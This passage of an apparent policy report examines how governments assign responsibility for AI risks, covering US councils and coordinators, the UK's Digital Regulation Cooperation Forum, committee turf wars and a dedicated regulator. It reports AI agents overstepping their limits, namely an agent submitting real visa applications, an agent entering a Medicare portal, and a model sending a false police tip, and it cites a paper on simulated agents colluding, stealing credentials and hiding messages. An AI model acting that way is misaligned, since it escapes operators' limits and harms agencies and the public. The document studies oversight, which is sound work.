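Congress went further with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which it created in 2010 after the financial crisis. The council has ten voting members, mostly the heads of financial regulators, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. Clayton sat on it as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term. A related research office can demand data from financial companies, and levies on large financial firms pay for both bodies.

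The council's best-known power is to designate a large company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, as a possible threat to the financial system. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company under stricter rules. A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the members in office, including the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore block it alone. With all ten seats filled, two-thirds means seven votes.

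This rule makes the council cautious. Suppose each member independently recognises 80% of real dangers. At least seven of the ten would then vote to act on about 88% of them. Requiring the Treasury Secretary to be one of the seven lowers this to about 73%, so the council would miss about 27% of real dangers, compared with 20% for a single regulator of the same quality. In exchange, independent errors would almost never lead the council to designate a harmless company. Real members read the same staff papers and talk to each other, so these figures aren't a forecast. But the rule suits decisions in which a false alarm would do serious harm. It would work badly in case B, where a government may need to hold back a dangerous model quickly.

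The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and federal judge Rosemary Collyer struck down its designation in March 2016. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into serious trouble, and that it had wrongly ignored the cost of designation to the company. The government later dropped its appeal. The council released the other three companies between 2016 and 2018, leaving none designated.

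Designation, or the wish to escape it, probably helped make one large company less dangerous, since GE Capital sold off much of its business before the council released it. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the council clarify who was responsible for monitoring which threats. But in 2016 the GAO found that the council had limited means of dealing with risks that did not come from a particular firm, because it could recommend action to regulators but generally could not require it. A similar council for AI might be able to designate a developer but still struggle with a hazard that arises from thousands of businesses using AI agents in the same careless way.

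### A coordinator with a budget to read

Congress made the National Cyber Director a permanent czar but gave the post few powers of command. The White House abolished its cybersecurity coordinator in 2018, and two years later GAO reported that it was unclear which official was ultimately responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. GAO urged Congress to consider creating a leader with enough authority to do the job. In January 2021, Congress created the National Cyber Director, a presidential adviser whom the Senate must confirm.

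The director leads the coordination of cyber policy, reviews agencies' budget proposals and tells agencies whether their plans fit the national strategy. The White House budget office may question an agency that ignores this advice, but the director can't move the agency's money. The director also doesn't command the agencies that do the technical work, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA).

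In 2024 GAO found that the strategy and its implementation plan fully met four of GAO's six criteria for a good national strategy. The plan lacked outcome measures and adequate cost estimates. The director's staff thought it unrealistic to produce outcome measures at that point, which is understandable because success in cybersecurity often means that nothing happened. Without cost estimates, however, reviewers have little to compare agency budgets with.

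The office can still bring agencies together on a shared assessment. On 2 December 2026 it issued a joint statement with the NSA and CISA about discoveries by American AI companies that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies, working with the companies, found no immediate and widespread threat but called for faster upgrades. The statement set no deadlines or technical requirements. The agencies also relied on the companies to disclose their discoveries, as the Australian government had relied on OpenAI.

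GAO's 2023 guide to interagency groups recommends that they agree on common outcomes, hold members accountable for progress, bridge differences in culture, sustain leadership, clarify roles, include the right participants, pool resources and information, and put agreements in writing. The list is based on auditors' experience, so it is more useful for spotting likely problems than as a proven method. The Super Intelligence Force made a decent start by this standard, with a charter and named committee leaders. But its leadership may last only 120 days, and press accounts of the charter mention no budget or staff of its own. A useful common outcome would be a shorter delay between an AI incident and the government hearing about it, which officials could measure in days.

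### Priorities from the centre

By late August 2026, the British government had moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. *Gates's call for AI coordination tests UK's sector-led model* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government still relied on sector regulators to deal with AI in their own fields. The Cabinet Office is well placed to notice when two departments' plans conflict or when neither has a plan. But the move created no new authority over developers, so it doesn't let the Cabinet Office make a company disclose test results.

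Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, similarly called in an essay on 26 August for each country to have a body able to set AI priorities across government agencies, because individual regulators could overlook risks that span several sectors. He also suggested that leaders consider an international organisation for risks that cross borders.

Gates was right about the blind spot. A body with an overview might have asked, before June 2026, which Australian agency was watching for AI agents that strayed outside a developer's tests. The power to set priorities would have made this somebody's task, which is the first part of ownership. It would not have provided a right to information or authority over OpenAI. Setting priorities also helps less in case C, which already has laws and enforcers.

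### Meetings without decisions

Critics often complain that all of these groups hold meetings and decide nothing. They argue that members keep their own powers and can refuse to use them, that the group needs broad agreement to do anything controversial, and that no one in particular faces consequences for delay. A group where all three are true will tend to put off hard choices and agree on further study.

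The Super Intelligence Force fits the first premise and perhaps the third. International Business Times UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had still announced no mandatory reporting after the November meeting. Two Democratic members of Congress had already objected in October. Lori Trahan said the Force lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authorisation, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only good publicity. It is a little early to count the absence of rules as a failure, since the Force's job is to recommend what the government should do and its report isn't due until February.

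Supporters of councils can reply that some have had the power to make decisions because a legislature gave it to them. The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a counterexample to the first two premises, since its designations could take effect with a two-thirds vote even if some regulators objected. But it made only four designations, and a court overturned one of them. An AI council with similar powers would need a voting rule suited to the hazard and enough technical staff to explain to a judge why a particular model was dangerous.

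Even a group that makes no decisions can be worth having if it gets a warning to the right people sooner. Case A allows a rough estimate of this benefit.

### Case A: the visa applications

In its first days, the Force received an American version of case A. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode, and disclosed it publicly in October.

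Clayton said the Force immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies, patch its systems and prevent a repeat (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). The Force's leaders also warned all developers that late notification "will not be tolerated", but named no penalty (quoted in Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Clayton used the incident to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting.

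The day after the Force's first meeting, the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. Under the practices, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, investigate the root cause, strengthen their controls before restarting, and share near-misses as well as incidents. The visa applications seem to fit this definition well, although they did not involve a conventional hack.

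If the Medicare breach had happened to an American agency with these arrangements in place, Michael's reporting channel could have removed most of the 9 days that the news spent inside the government. The Force's warning might also have removed the 29 days for which OpenAI kept the news to itself, if the company had taken the warning seriously. Together, they could have cut at most 38 days, or about two-fifths of the 92-day delay.

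The other 54 days would depend on how well the developer monitored its own agents, which the new practices encourage but do not require. A second Anthropic incident suggests that detection is still the slow part. One of the company's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it only in late September and told the police in early October.

Legal authority is a harder problem than speed. The Justice Department's task force concentrates on foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A developer whose agent accidentally gets into a government website may have broken no criminal law. The FTC might act if it considered the product unsafe or the company's promises misleading, but it would have to bring the case under a consumer protection law. Clayton insists that a company is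 responsible when its product hacks a website, but no court has settled how far existing law supports that view.

For now, Clayton would have to answer to the president for a bad response, whether or not an intelligence chief should be responsible for loss of control. If the Force closes in February without a successor, a developer that finds its agent on a government website will have a set of voluntary practices to follow and three agencies it can choose to notify.

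## The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four British regulators coordinate their work on AI without a czar or a law that requires them to. The competition, data protection and communications regulators launched the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020. The financial regulator, at first an observer, became a full member in April 2021, according to the FCA. The members are:

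- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.
- Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers.

A single product can easily concern several of the forum's member regulators. For example, the forum's advice about AI in online health discussion groups had to cover data protection, online safety and consumer law.

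### How the forum works

The DRCF has no legal personality and no powers, so it can't make rules or fine anyone. It doesn't give its members formal advice or directions. The members fund it equally and lend it experts for particular projects. An annual workplan sets out the projects. According to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025), the DRCF had a core team of 16 in April 2025 under its chief executive, Kate Jones. The head of the FCA was then handing over the chair to the head of the CMA.

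The forum costs little by government standards. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* records that the ICO paid £81,754 towards its budget in 2022–23. If the four member regulators had each paid the same, the budget would have been about £327,000. The full cost was higher because the ICO also lent the forum three members of staff at its own expense.

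Nobody in the forum can order its members to cooperate. The Cabinet Office, by contrast, coordinates departments on behalf of a prime minister who can ultimately tell ministers to comply. Each regulator in the forum enforces its own statutes and answers for its own decisions, and ministers generally cannot tell an independent regulator how to decide a case. When the government wrote to the forum about its priorities in 2022, it "invited" the members to consider working together on AI governance, according to Financial Institutions News.

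Under the five-part definition of ownership, the forum has some money and staff but lacks the other four parts. Any legal duties and powers belong to its members.

### Joint research and the advice hub

Much of the forum's work on AI has been research. During 2024/25 it surveyed 750 organisations that develop or use generative AI, and gathered data from 4,000 consumers. Of the consumers, 92% had heard of generative AI and 70% wanted developers to do more to stop their tools creating harmful content. The DRCF estimated that joint AI research had probably saved each regulator £200,000. The estimate is fair if all four would otherwise have paid for similar research, but a regulator short of money might have gone without.

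The forum's most ambitious project was the AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded pilot that ran for a year from April 2024. It offered free, informal advice to businesses whose products fell under at least two of the four regulators. One regulator led the drafting of each answer, and every regulator involved had to approve it.

The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives the results:

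| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 30 |
| Full answers | 9 |
| Partial help | 11 |
| Target time for an answer | 8 weeks (56 days) |
| Actual time for accepted applications | 93 to 169 days |
| Total cost, including set-up | £1,269,248 |

Even the fastest answer took over 50% longer than planned. The cost was about £63,000 per organisation helped, but this includes marketing, an evaluation and other start-up work that a permanent service would not need to repeat every year.

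The forum hired the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a consultancy, to evaluate the pilot independently. Businesses told the evaluators that they understood the rules better and had saved time and money, and one made the UK a priority market after getting advice. Regulators also gained experience of working together. These reports are encouraging, but 20 organisations' accounts of their own experience can't show how they would have fared without the Hub. Most applicants were small or micro businesses, so the pilot also provides little evidence of how the forum would deal with a frontier developer.

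The evaluators recommended continuing the Hub on a slightly larger scale, alongside other services such as short, intensive projects on a single topic. The DRCF has since launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, and in September 2025 it announced £800,000 for a digital library of regulations.

Some of the delay came from applicants who needed help working out what to ask, some from regulators that were still writing the relevant guidance, and some from differences in approval procedures. Joint approval is also slow in itself. If each of the four regulators has an 80% chance of approving a draft on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all four approve it on time is only about 41%. The Hub's staff reduced the delay by sharing early drafts to find disagreements sooner.

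### Personal AI agents

The forum published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) on 31 March, almost three months before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. According to Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI*, the paper described agents that, in simulated conditions, colluded with each other, stole credentials and hid messages in ordinary text. Its recommendations to businesses included keeping records of what agents do and limiting their access to data. But the forum said the paper was no guide to the "current or future policy" of any member, and none of the four regulators committed itself to acting on the risks.

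The members became more specific in the autumn, as technology companies prepared to launch personal agents in Britain. On 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) explained how existing law applied to such agents. On 16 November the members wrote to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the Minister for AI, which suggests how widely the subject was spread across government. They expected companies to approach regulators early and meet the legal requirements before launch. They wrote that some companies had done so, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

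Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK eight days later. Muse could renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online. Seers reports in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* that the British version, unlike the American one, could not see users' bank balances or investments. Meta said it would connect Muse to British banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

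Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO.

This is the best evidence so far that the forum's approach can work, because three regulators dealt with the same product at about the same time and Meta adapted it. How much credit the forum deserves is unclear. Financial law already requires companies to get authorisation for certain services, so Meta would have had a reason to leave out the banking features even if the regulators had never met. The forum probably made it harder for a company to satisfy one regulator and forget the others.

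The work also had gaps. Malcolm (2026) wrote in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the ICO's guidance on agents was due in spring 2027, months after Muse arrived. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) credited the regulators with acting but pointed out that public services were not their main concern. He knew of nobody senior in government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. A forum of regulators can't fill that gap, because ministers decide how the government runs its own services.

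### Should the forum have powers?

The strongest argument for the forum is practical. Regulators can start cooperating as soon as they agree to, whereas Australia's promised AI regulator has to wait for legislation. The members keep their specialists and existing powers, and companies are less likely to receive contradictory advice. The members can also drop a failed project without new legislation.

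One weakness is that the forum leaves out many regulators, including the medicines regulator, the Health and Safety Executive and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, although AI affects the work of all three. The forum could add members. A separate British forum on quantum technologies has nine founding regulators, including those for medicines, aviation and energy. But if nine regulators had to approve every piece of advice, and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the deadline, all nine would meet it only about 13% of the time. A larger forum would do better to involve only the regulators each question concerns, as the Hub did.

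The other weakness is that a member can refuse to follow what the others agree. In 2019 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for a new Digital Authority to coordinate regulators. In December 2021 it proposed turning the forum into a statutory Digital Regulation Board that could resolve conflicts by directing its members. Ministers did not adopt the proposal for a statutory board, and the forum remains voluntary.

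A board with these powers could settle disputes that the forum has to leave open, for instance when one regulator wants a company to share data with competitors and another wants the data kept private. But if the board ordered the ICO to accept an arrangement that the ICO thought broke data protection law, Parliament would have to decide whose judgement prevailed and who would answer for the result in court.

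The proposal would not have closed the main gap for frontier AI, which is that no member of the forum has a duty to address loss of control or the safety of frontier models. A board can only direct regulators to use the powers they already have, so compulsory cooperation would not give any of them authority over a developer's internal tests. Closing the gap would require a new duty for an existing regulator, or the single AI regulator that some parliamentarians want.

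### Cases B and C

Each member's remit suggests what it could do if a model helped someone work towards a biological weapon (case B) or if hiring software unlawfully rejected applicants (case C).

| Member | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| CMA | Might act if the developer misled consumers about safety | Little direct role |
| ICO | Little, unless the case involves personal data | Can investigate how the employer used applicants' data |
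| Ofcom | Might act if weapon instructions spread on an online platform | Little direct role |
| FCA | Can check whether financial firms have proper controls against financial crime | Little, unless the employer is a financial firm |

In case C, the ICO can demand information from an employer and open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. But the ICO enforces data protection law, and the unlawful part of this case is discrimination. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law, and individual applicants can take a claim to an employment tribunal. If the Commission were invited to take part, the forum could help it and the ICO agree on what fair hiring software looks like.

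Case B shows the limits of the forum's approach much more clearly. Each member could deal with a related problem, such as a misleading advertisement or a suspicious payment, but most of these powers would become useful only after the AI model was on sale. None of the four has a general power to block a model's release on the grounds that it helps people make weapons. The AI Security Institute can test models for this danger, but it is neither a member of the forum nor a regulator. If a developer brought an alarming test result to the forum, the staff's most useful response would be to pass it on to the security services.

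### Similar forums abroad

DP-REG's *Foreword from the Chair* describes an international network that links the British forum with similar groups in Australia, Canada, Ireland and the Netherlands. Like the forum, the network is voluntary, and its members share research and try to harmonise standards.

Australia's version, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), brings together the regulators for competition, communications, online safety and information. Australia has a separate eSafety Commissioner for online safety, which Ofcom regulates in the UK. DP-REG has no financial regulator, so a product like Muse could raise questions about financial advice that no member was responsible for answering.

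The DP-REG priorities for 2026–28 include improving members' systems for sharing information and the permissions that govern what they may share. Regulators often hold confidential company data that they may not be entitled to share with each other, even if they are willing.

The Australian regulators made their cooperation more formal by signing a memorandum of understanding on 17 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital platform regulators forum's adopted memorandum of understanding*.

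## Turf conflicts between agencies and between committees

The Australian regulators signed their memorandum willingly, but agencies that share a problem often quarrel over it. A turf conflict is a dispute between bodies over who controls a task or who must take on an unwanted one. Agencies fight for tasks that bring money and status, and try to avoid those that mostly bring blame. Fights are easy to spot because the losers complain to reporters and legislators, but when every agency avoids a task, people may not notice until something goes wrong.

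### Why agencies value autonomy

People often assume that officials want their agencies to grow. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He accepted that an agency head would rather have a large budget than a small one, other things being equal. But he thought agency heads cared at least as much about autonomy, meaning a distinct task with few rivals and few outsiders able to interfere. Wilson described how an agency head who wanted autonomy would behave:

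- Look for tasks that nobody else performs.
- Fight organisations that try to perform the agency's own tasks.
- Avoid tasks that differ greatly from the agency's main mission.
- Be wary of joint ventures.
- Avoid tasks that create divided or hostile constituencies.
- Avoid repeating whatever has brought the agency trouble before.

The FBI under J. Edgar Hoover long resisted taking on drug enforcement. The work would have brought money and staff but also exposed agents to bribery.

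Wilson's first rule suggests that agencies should volunteer to handle an unassigned risk. For loss of control, most of his other rules suggest the opposite. The subject is far from the main mission of most existing agencies, it requires joint work with companies and other departments, and it divides AI developers from their critics. An agency that took it on would get little credit if nothing went wrong and would face a public inquiry if something did. We should therefore expect agencies to avoid an unassigned AI risk at first, and to start fighting over it once the government attaches money or powers to it.

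The Medicare breach (case A) fits this prediction but doesn't confirm it. No Australian agency is known to have refused the job of watching for stray AI agents, and officials may not have thought of it. In the biological weapon case (case B), intelligence and health agencies already work on related problems, so a fight over who sees a developer's test results is more likely. In the hiring system case (case C), the existing enforcers have jurisdiction to protect from a new AI regulator.

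### Committees have turf too

Legislatures also divide their work by subject. Each committee of the US Congress handles certain laws and oversees certain agencies. Its chair controls the agenda and hearings and decides which bills reach a vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026), so a chair who loses a subject loses a good deal of power.

A dispute in the House of Representatives in late November 2026 shows how dividing a subject between committees can leave part of it uncovered. Three committees had planned to question Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about whether advanced American chips had reached China in breach of export controls. The Republican majority then dropped the Intelligence Committee from the hearing. According to *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (International Business Times Australia, 2026), a Republican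 spokesperson said the other two committees would cover unclassified matters and the Intelligence Committee would hold a separate classified hearing. But a Democratic spokesperson said the committee's chair had not yet formally requested one, and unless he does, no committee will ask the classified questions.

### The Senate dispute over an AI committee

Some senators wanted a committee devoted to AI. On 9 September, Ruben Gallego asked for a select committee, which the Senate creates for a particular purpose. Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September, writing that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". He promised that the committee would "complement, not displace" the existing ones, but he did not specify its members or detailed jurisdiction (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

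After the Democrats won the Senate in November, the idea became part of their leadership contest. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggesting a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

Van Hollen replied on 22 November by proposing a joint committee of senators and representatives. He argued that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He also wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which once gave it independent technical advice. Like Luján, he said the new committee would not take over existing committees' legislative work (International Business Times UK, *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*).

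The senators whose committees already handled AI were less enthusiastic. In an Associated Press story that WFTV republished, Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, said he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, did not immediately endorse the idea either. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

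Cruz was objecting to something that Hickenlooper and Van Hollen said they did not want, but he had found the weakness in their proposals. A new committee that can write bills takes power from existing chairs, who will resist it. The chairs would more easily accept a committee that can't write bills, but it would have to persuade them to act on its findings. Wyden's request for specifics was reasonable because these problems depend on what the committee is allowed to do.

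Congress has created select committees both with and without the power to write bills. In 2007 the House created one on climate change that could hold hearings but not write bills. The main climate bill of 2009 went through the Energy and Commerce Committee instead, and a new Republican majority let the select committee lapse in 2011. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, can write bills and still exists. The Senate reserved seats on it for members of four committees that already dealt with intelligence, which gave those committees some influence over it.

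House Democrats used a similar tactic in December 2025, when they made the senior Democrats on two committees with a claim to AI the ex officio co-chairs of their own AI commission (Office of Representative Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025). The commission cannot send bills to the House. When its leaders rejected a bipartisan draft AI law in June 2026, one of them stressed that the commission spoke only for itself. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, meanwhile said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026).

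Schumer won the Senate leadership vote on 1 December by 38 to 12. This makes a joint committee less likely, because Van Hollen, its best-known supporter, lost and Schumer had been preparing his AI plans with the incoming committee chairs. It does not rule out a select committee. Senators chose between two leaders in a secret ballot, so the result doesn't show how many want a new committee. CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* suggests that Schumer may still take up some of Van Hollen's priorities. *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Luján also joined Schumer's leadership team.

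The existing committees' record is a fair reason to try something else, but special panels have done no better. Schumer's bipartisan working group published a roadmap on AI in 2024 that left much of the next step to the existing committees, and in November 2026 Hickenlooper complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that earlier working groups and new committees also failed to advance bills beyond basic proposals and roadmaps.

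### How committees shape the choice of owner

Committee turf can influence which department Congress puts in charge of a risk. In the Senate, each new bill goes to the committee that handles its main subject. Senators who want a bill to progress therefore have a reason to write it so that it goes to a committee where they have influence. The committee's members have a reason to prefer an agency they already oversee, because they would then oversee the new programme as well.

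In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King showed that when a new subject fits no committee's written remit, the first referrals set precedents that the parliamentarians tend to follow. A committee can therefore gain jurisdiction over a subject by being early with a bill.

The Congressional Record lists six sponsors of a 2023 AI bill, including Hickenlooper and Luján, and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. All six sat on that committee, and the bill gave its main tasks to the Commerce Department. This is consistent with the influence of committee turf, but the department was also a defensible choice because it includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had worked on AI standards for years. The sponsors might therefore have chosen it anyway. It is similarly unclear whether committee turf influenced other bills that would put different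 departments in charge.

Choosing the Commerce Department as lead agency doesn't settle which committee will oversee the work. The Senate Banking Committee oversees the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers chip export controls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Congressmember's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). If Congress asked the department both to set safety standards for AI models and to restrict exports of the chips that run them, the secretary could have to answer to two committees with different priorities.

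### Homeland Security's 88 committees

The Department of Homeland Security is the best-known example of divided oversight. Congress created it in 2002 by combining all or part of 22 agencies, including the Coast Guard, the customs service and the Secret Service. The committees that had overseen these agencies mostly continued to do so. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended that each chamber have a single principal committee for the department.

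Congress followed this advice only in part. The House made its Homeland Security Committee permanent in 2005, and the Senate added homeland security to an existing committee's remit, but other committees kept oversight of large parts of the department. *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Future of Life Institute, May 2026) still listed the House Judiciary Committee as one of the department's overseers.

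Divided oversight takes up the time of an agency's leaders, who have to prepare testimony and reports for many committees. It can also make the agency less unified. A Coast Guard commander who dislikes an order from headquarters can appeal to the committee that has always looked after the Coast Guard, and no committee has to decide whether the Coast Guard's ships matter more than airport security.

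Passing laws for the whole department is difficult too. In January 2017 the chairs of eight House committees agreed to cooperate on the department's first full reauthorisation, a law that would update its powers and structure. The House passed the bill that July, but the chairs' agreement did not bind the Senate, which never voted on it.

The harm done by the 88 committees is hard to measure. An expert witness told the commission that they were perhaps the largest obstacle to the department's development, but merging 22 agencies would have been difficult under any oversight. A committee that held one hearing a year would also count the same as one that held twenty. And many overseers may notice failures that a single overseer would miss, as Landau's defence of overlap suggests, though they may also give contradictory orders.

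### Would a new body only add a contestant?

Opponents of a new AI body can turn all this into an argument:

1. Existing agencies will keep their powers over AI.
2. The new body's remit will overlap with theirs.
3. Agencies defend their territory, so more overlap will produce more disputes.
4. The disputes will cost more than the new body contributes.

Adding a sixth agency to a field of five raises the number of pairs that could come into conflict from 10 to 15, assuming every agency has a reason to quarrel with every other. That assumption is often weak for an orphaned risk, because no existing agency has a strong claim to the core of the task. The legislature can also choose whether a new agency increases the total. If it creates a sixth body and removes two of the original five from the field, four remain, and they form six pairs.

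Supporters of a new body have proposed several ways to limit the remaining disputes. American experience with them is mixed.

Two agencies can sign a written agreement on who does what. The commissions that regulate energy markets and futures trading agreed in 2005 to share information, but later disagreed over which of them could punish a trader accused of manipulating gas prices. The energy commission fined him $30 million. The futures commission sided with him in court on jurisdiction, and the court threw out the fine in 2013. In 2010, Congress had given the two commissions 180 days to negotiate a way to resolve such conflicts, but they didn't sign that agreement until January 2014, almost three years late.

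The FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives signed a memorandum on explosives investigations in 2008, but the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2009 that they were still disputing who should lead. This well-known failure suggests that signing an agreement isn't enough to settle who leads when both agencies want the same case. It doesn't show how often agreements fail, because those that work rarely attract an audit or a lawsuit.

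A law can require one agency to consult another before it acts. American agencies must consult wildlife officials before they approve a project that may affect an endangered species. *Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) examined more than 88,000 consultations with the Fish and Wildlife Service over about seven years. It found no project that the service had stopped or extensively altered because of the danger to a species. Agencies can evidently work under such a duty, at least when someone can sue them for ignoring it. Critics might reply that consultation is ineffective if it never stops a project, although projects may have changed before the formal stage. In case B, a consultation with a short deadline would let health officials see a test result without giving them a veto.

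One official can be given the power to settle disputes between agencies. A 1979 US executive order requires agencies whose heads the president can dismiss at will to take unresolved legal disputes to the Attorney General, including disputes over which agency has jurisdiction. The order only encourages independent agencies, such as the federal securities and derivatives regulators, to do so. In February 2025, President Trump ordered executive agencies, including independent ones, to follow the president's and the Attorney General's interpretation of the law. A ruling can end a dispute quickly, but the losing agency may still be slow to cooperate.

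The legislature can transfer the old agency's powers along with the task, so that the old agency no longer has authority over it. This is the most reliable way to end a dispute over who may act, but the hardest to get through Congress, because committees lose jurisdiction too. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it moved agencies into the department but left most committee jurisdictions in place, so the department answers to many committees.

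All four methods work best when at least two agencies want the task. If an AI agent gets out of a developer's test and no agency wants to deal with it, nobody will draft a memorandum or bring a dispute to the Attorney General. Somebody at the centre of government has to assign the task without waiting for a complaint. Under British emergency planning rules, the Cabinet Office decides which department leads when this is unclear. The rule applies to emergencies, so a minister who wanted to use it for loss of control would have to extend it to risks that have not yet caused an emergency.

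## A dedicated AI regulator

Most governments have no body with suitable powers to which a president or prime minister could assign the risks from frontier models. This explains much of the appeal of a dedicated regulator, a body created mainly to make and enforce rules on AI. Australia has promised one, the European Union already has something close to one, and members of the US Congress proposed several in 2026.

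### The argument and its premises

The case for a dedicated regulator usually runs like this:

1. Some AI risks arise in the model, before anyone has put it to use in a particular sector.
2. Sector regulators can neither see these risks in time nor stop them.
3. The necessary expertise is scarce, so the government has to pool it.
4. One body should therefore have the duty to deal with these risks.

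The first premise holds for two of the three test cases. In case A, the agent strayed into the Medicare portal during the developer's own test. In case B, the help with a biological weapon comes from a general-purpose model that most customers use for harmless work. But in case C, the harm arises when an employer relies on software to reject job applicants, and the bodies that enforce employment and discrimination law already deal with employers. So the argument supports a regulator for frontier models but gives little reason to take hiring software away from the existing enforcers.

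The second premise is too strong. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC works across sectors, enforcing a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can compel companies to produce documents and answer questions. An existing agency can therefore learn a good deal about a developer if it decides to investigate.

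Stopping a dangerous model is harder. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. This test suits a product that harms its buyers, but it fits case B awkwardly because most victims of a biological weapon would never have used the model. A false promise about safety would be easier to punish, but a developer that promised nothing would escape that charge. Developers also don't need the FTC's permission to release a model. The investigation is good evidence that existing law gives a right to information, but so far it shows little about whether that law gives authority to act.

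State law may reach further. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models until a third party had approved its safeguards. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), an article sympathetic to the motion, reports that he called ChatGPT defectively designed and a public nuisance. If the court agreed, it would be using a very old legal doctrine to do what several new bills are meant to do. But the decision would rest with a judge in one state, and Uthmeier's examples mostly concern what ChatGPT told its users, such as advice on self-harm. Even if the court accepted them, it would not have decided whether a model that had not yet harmed anyone was too dangerous to release.

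The third premise is true, but it supports a shared pool of experts more than it supports a regulator. A safety institute could employ the specialists and lend them to whichever agency had a case. The need to pool experts is an argument for a single regulator only if the experts also have to make the decisions, which is plausible in an emergency but less so in an ordinary investigation.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a new body would use its powers better than existing bodies would use the same powers. Congress could give the FTC authority to halt a model. Even if one body should have the duty, it doesn't follow that only one should be allowed to act, though some of the American proposals treat these as the same thing.

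### Where to put the regulator

The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, compares three locations for a new AI authority but doesn't recommend one. It starts from the view that governments should regulate AI by sector and concentrate on "high consequence" uses. The new authority would set common requirements for identifying these uses, then either review AI tools itself or send them to the right sector regulator.

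A standalone agency would build expertise and institutional memory, and its work on AI would be less likely to be neglected than in a department with older duties. *Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a one-page summary from the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, adds that such an agency could respond more flexibly to changes in technology. But it would cost the most to set up, since it would need its own lawyers, personnel office and computer systems. It might also take work away from regulators that know their sectors well.

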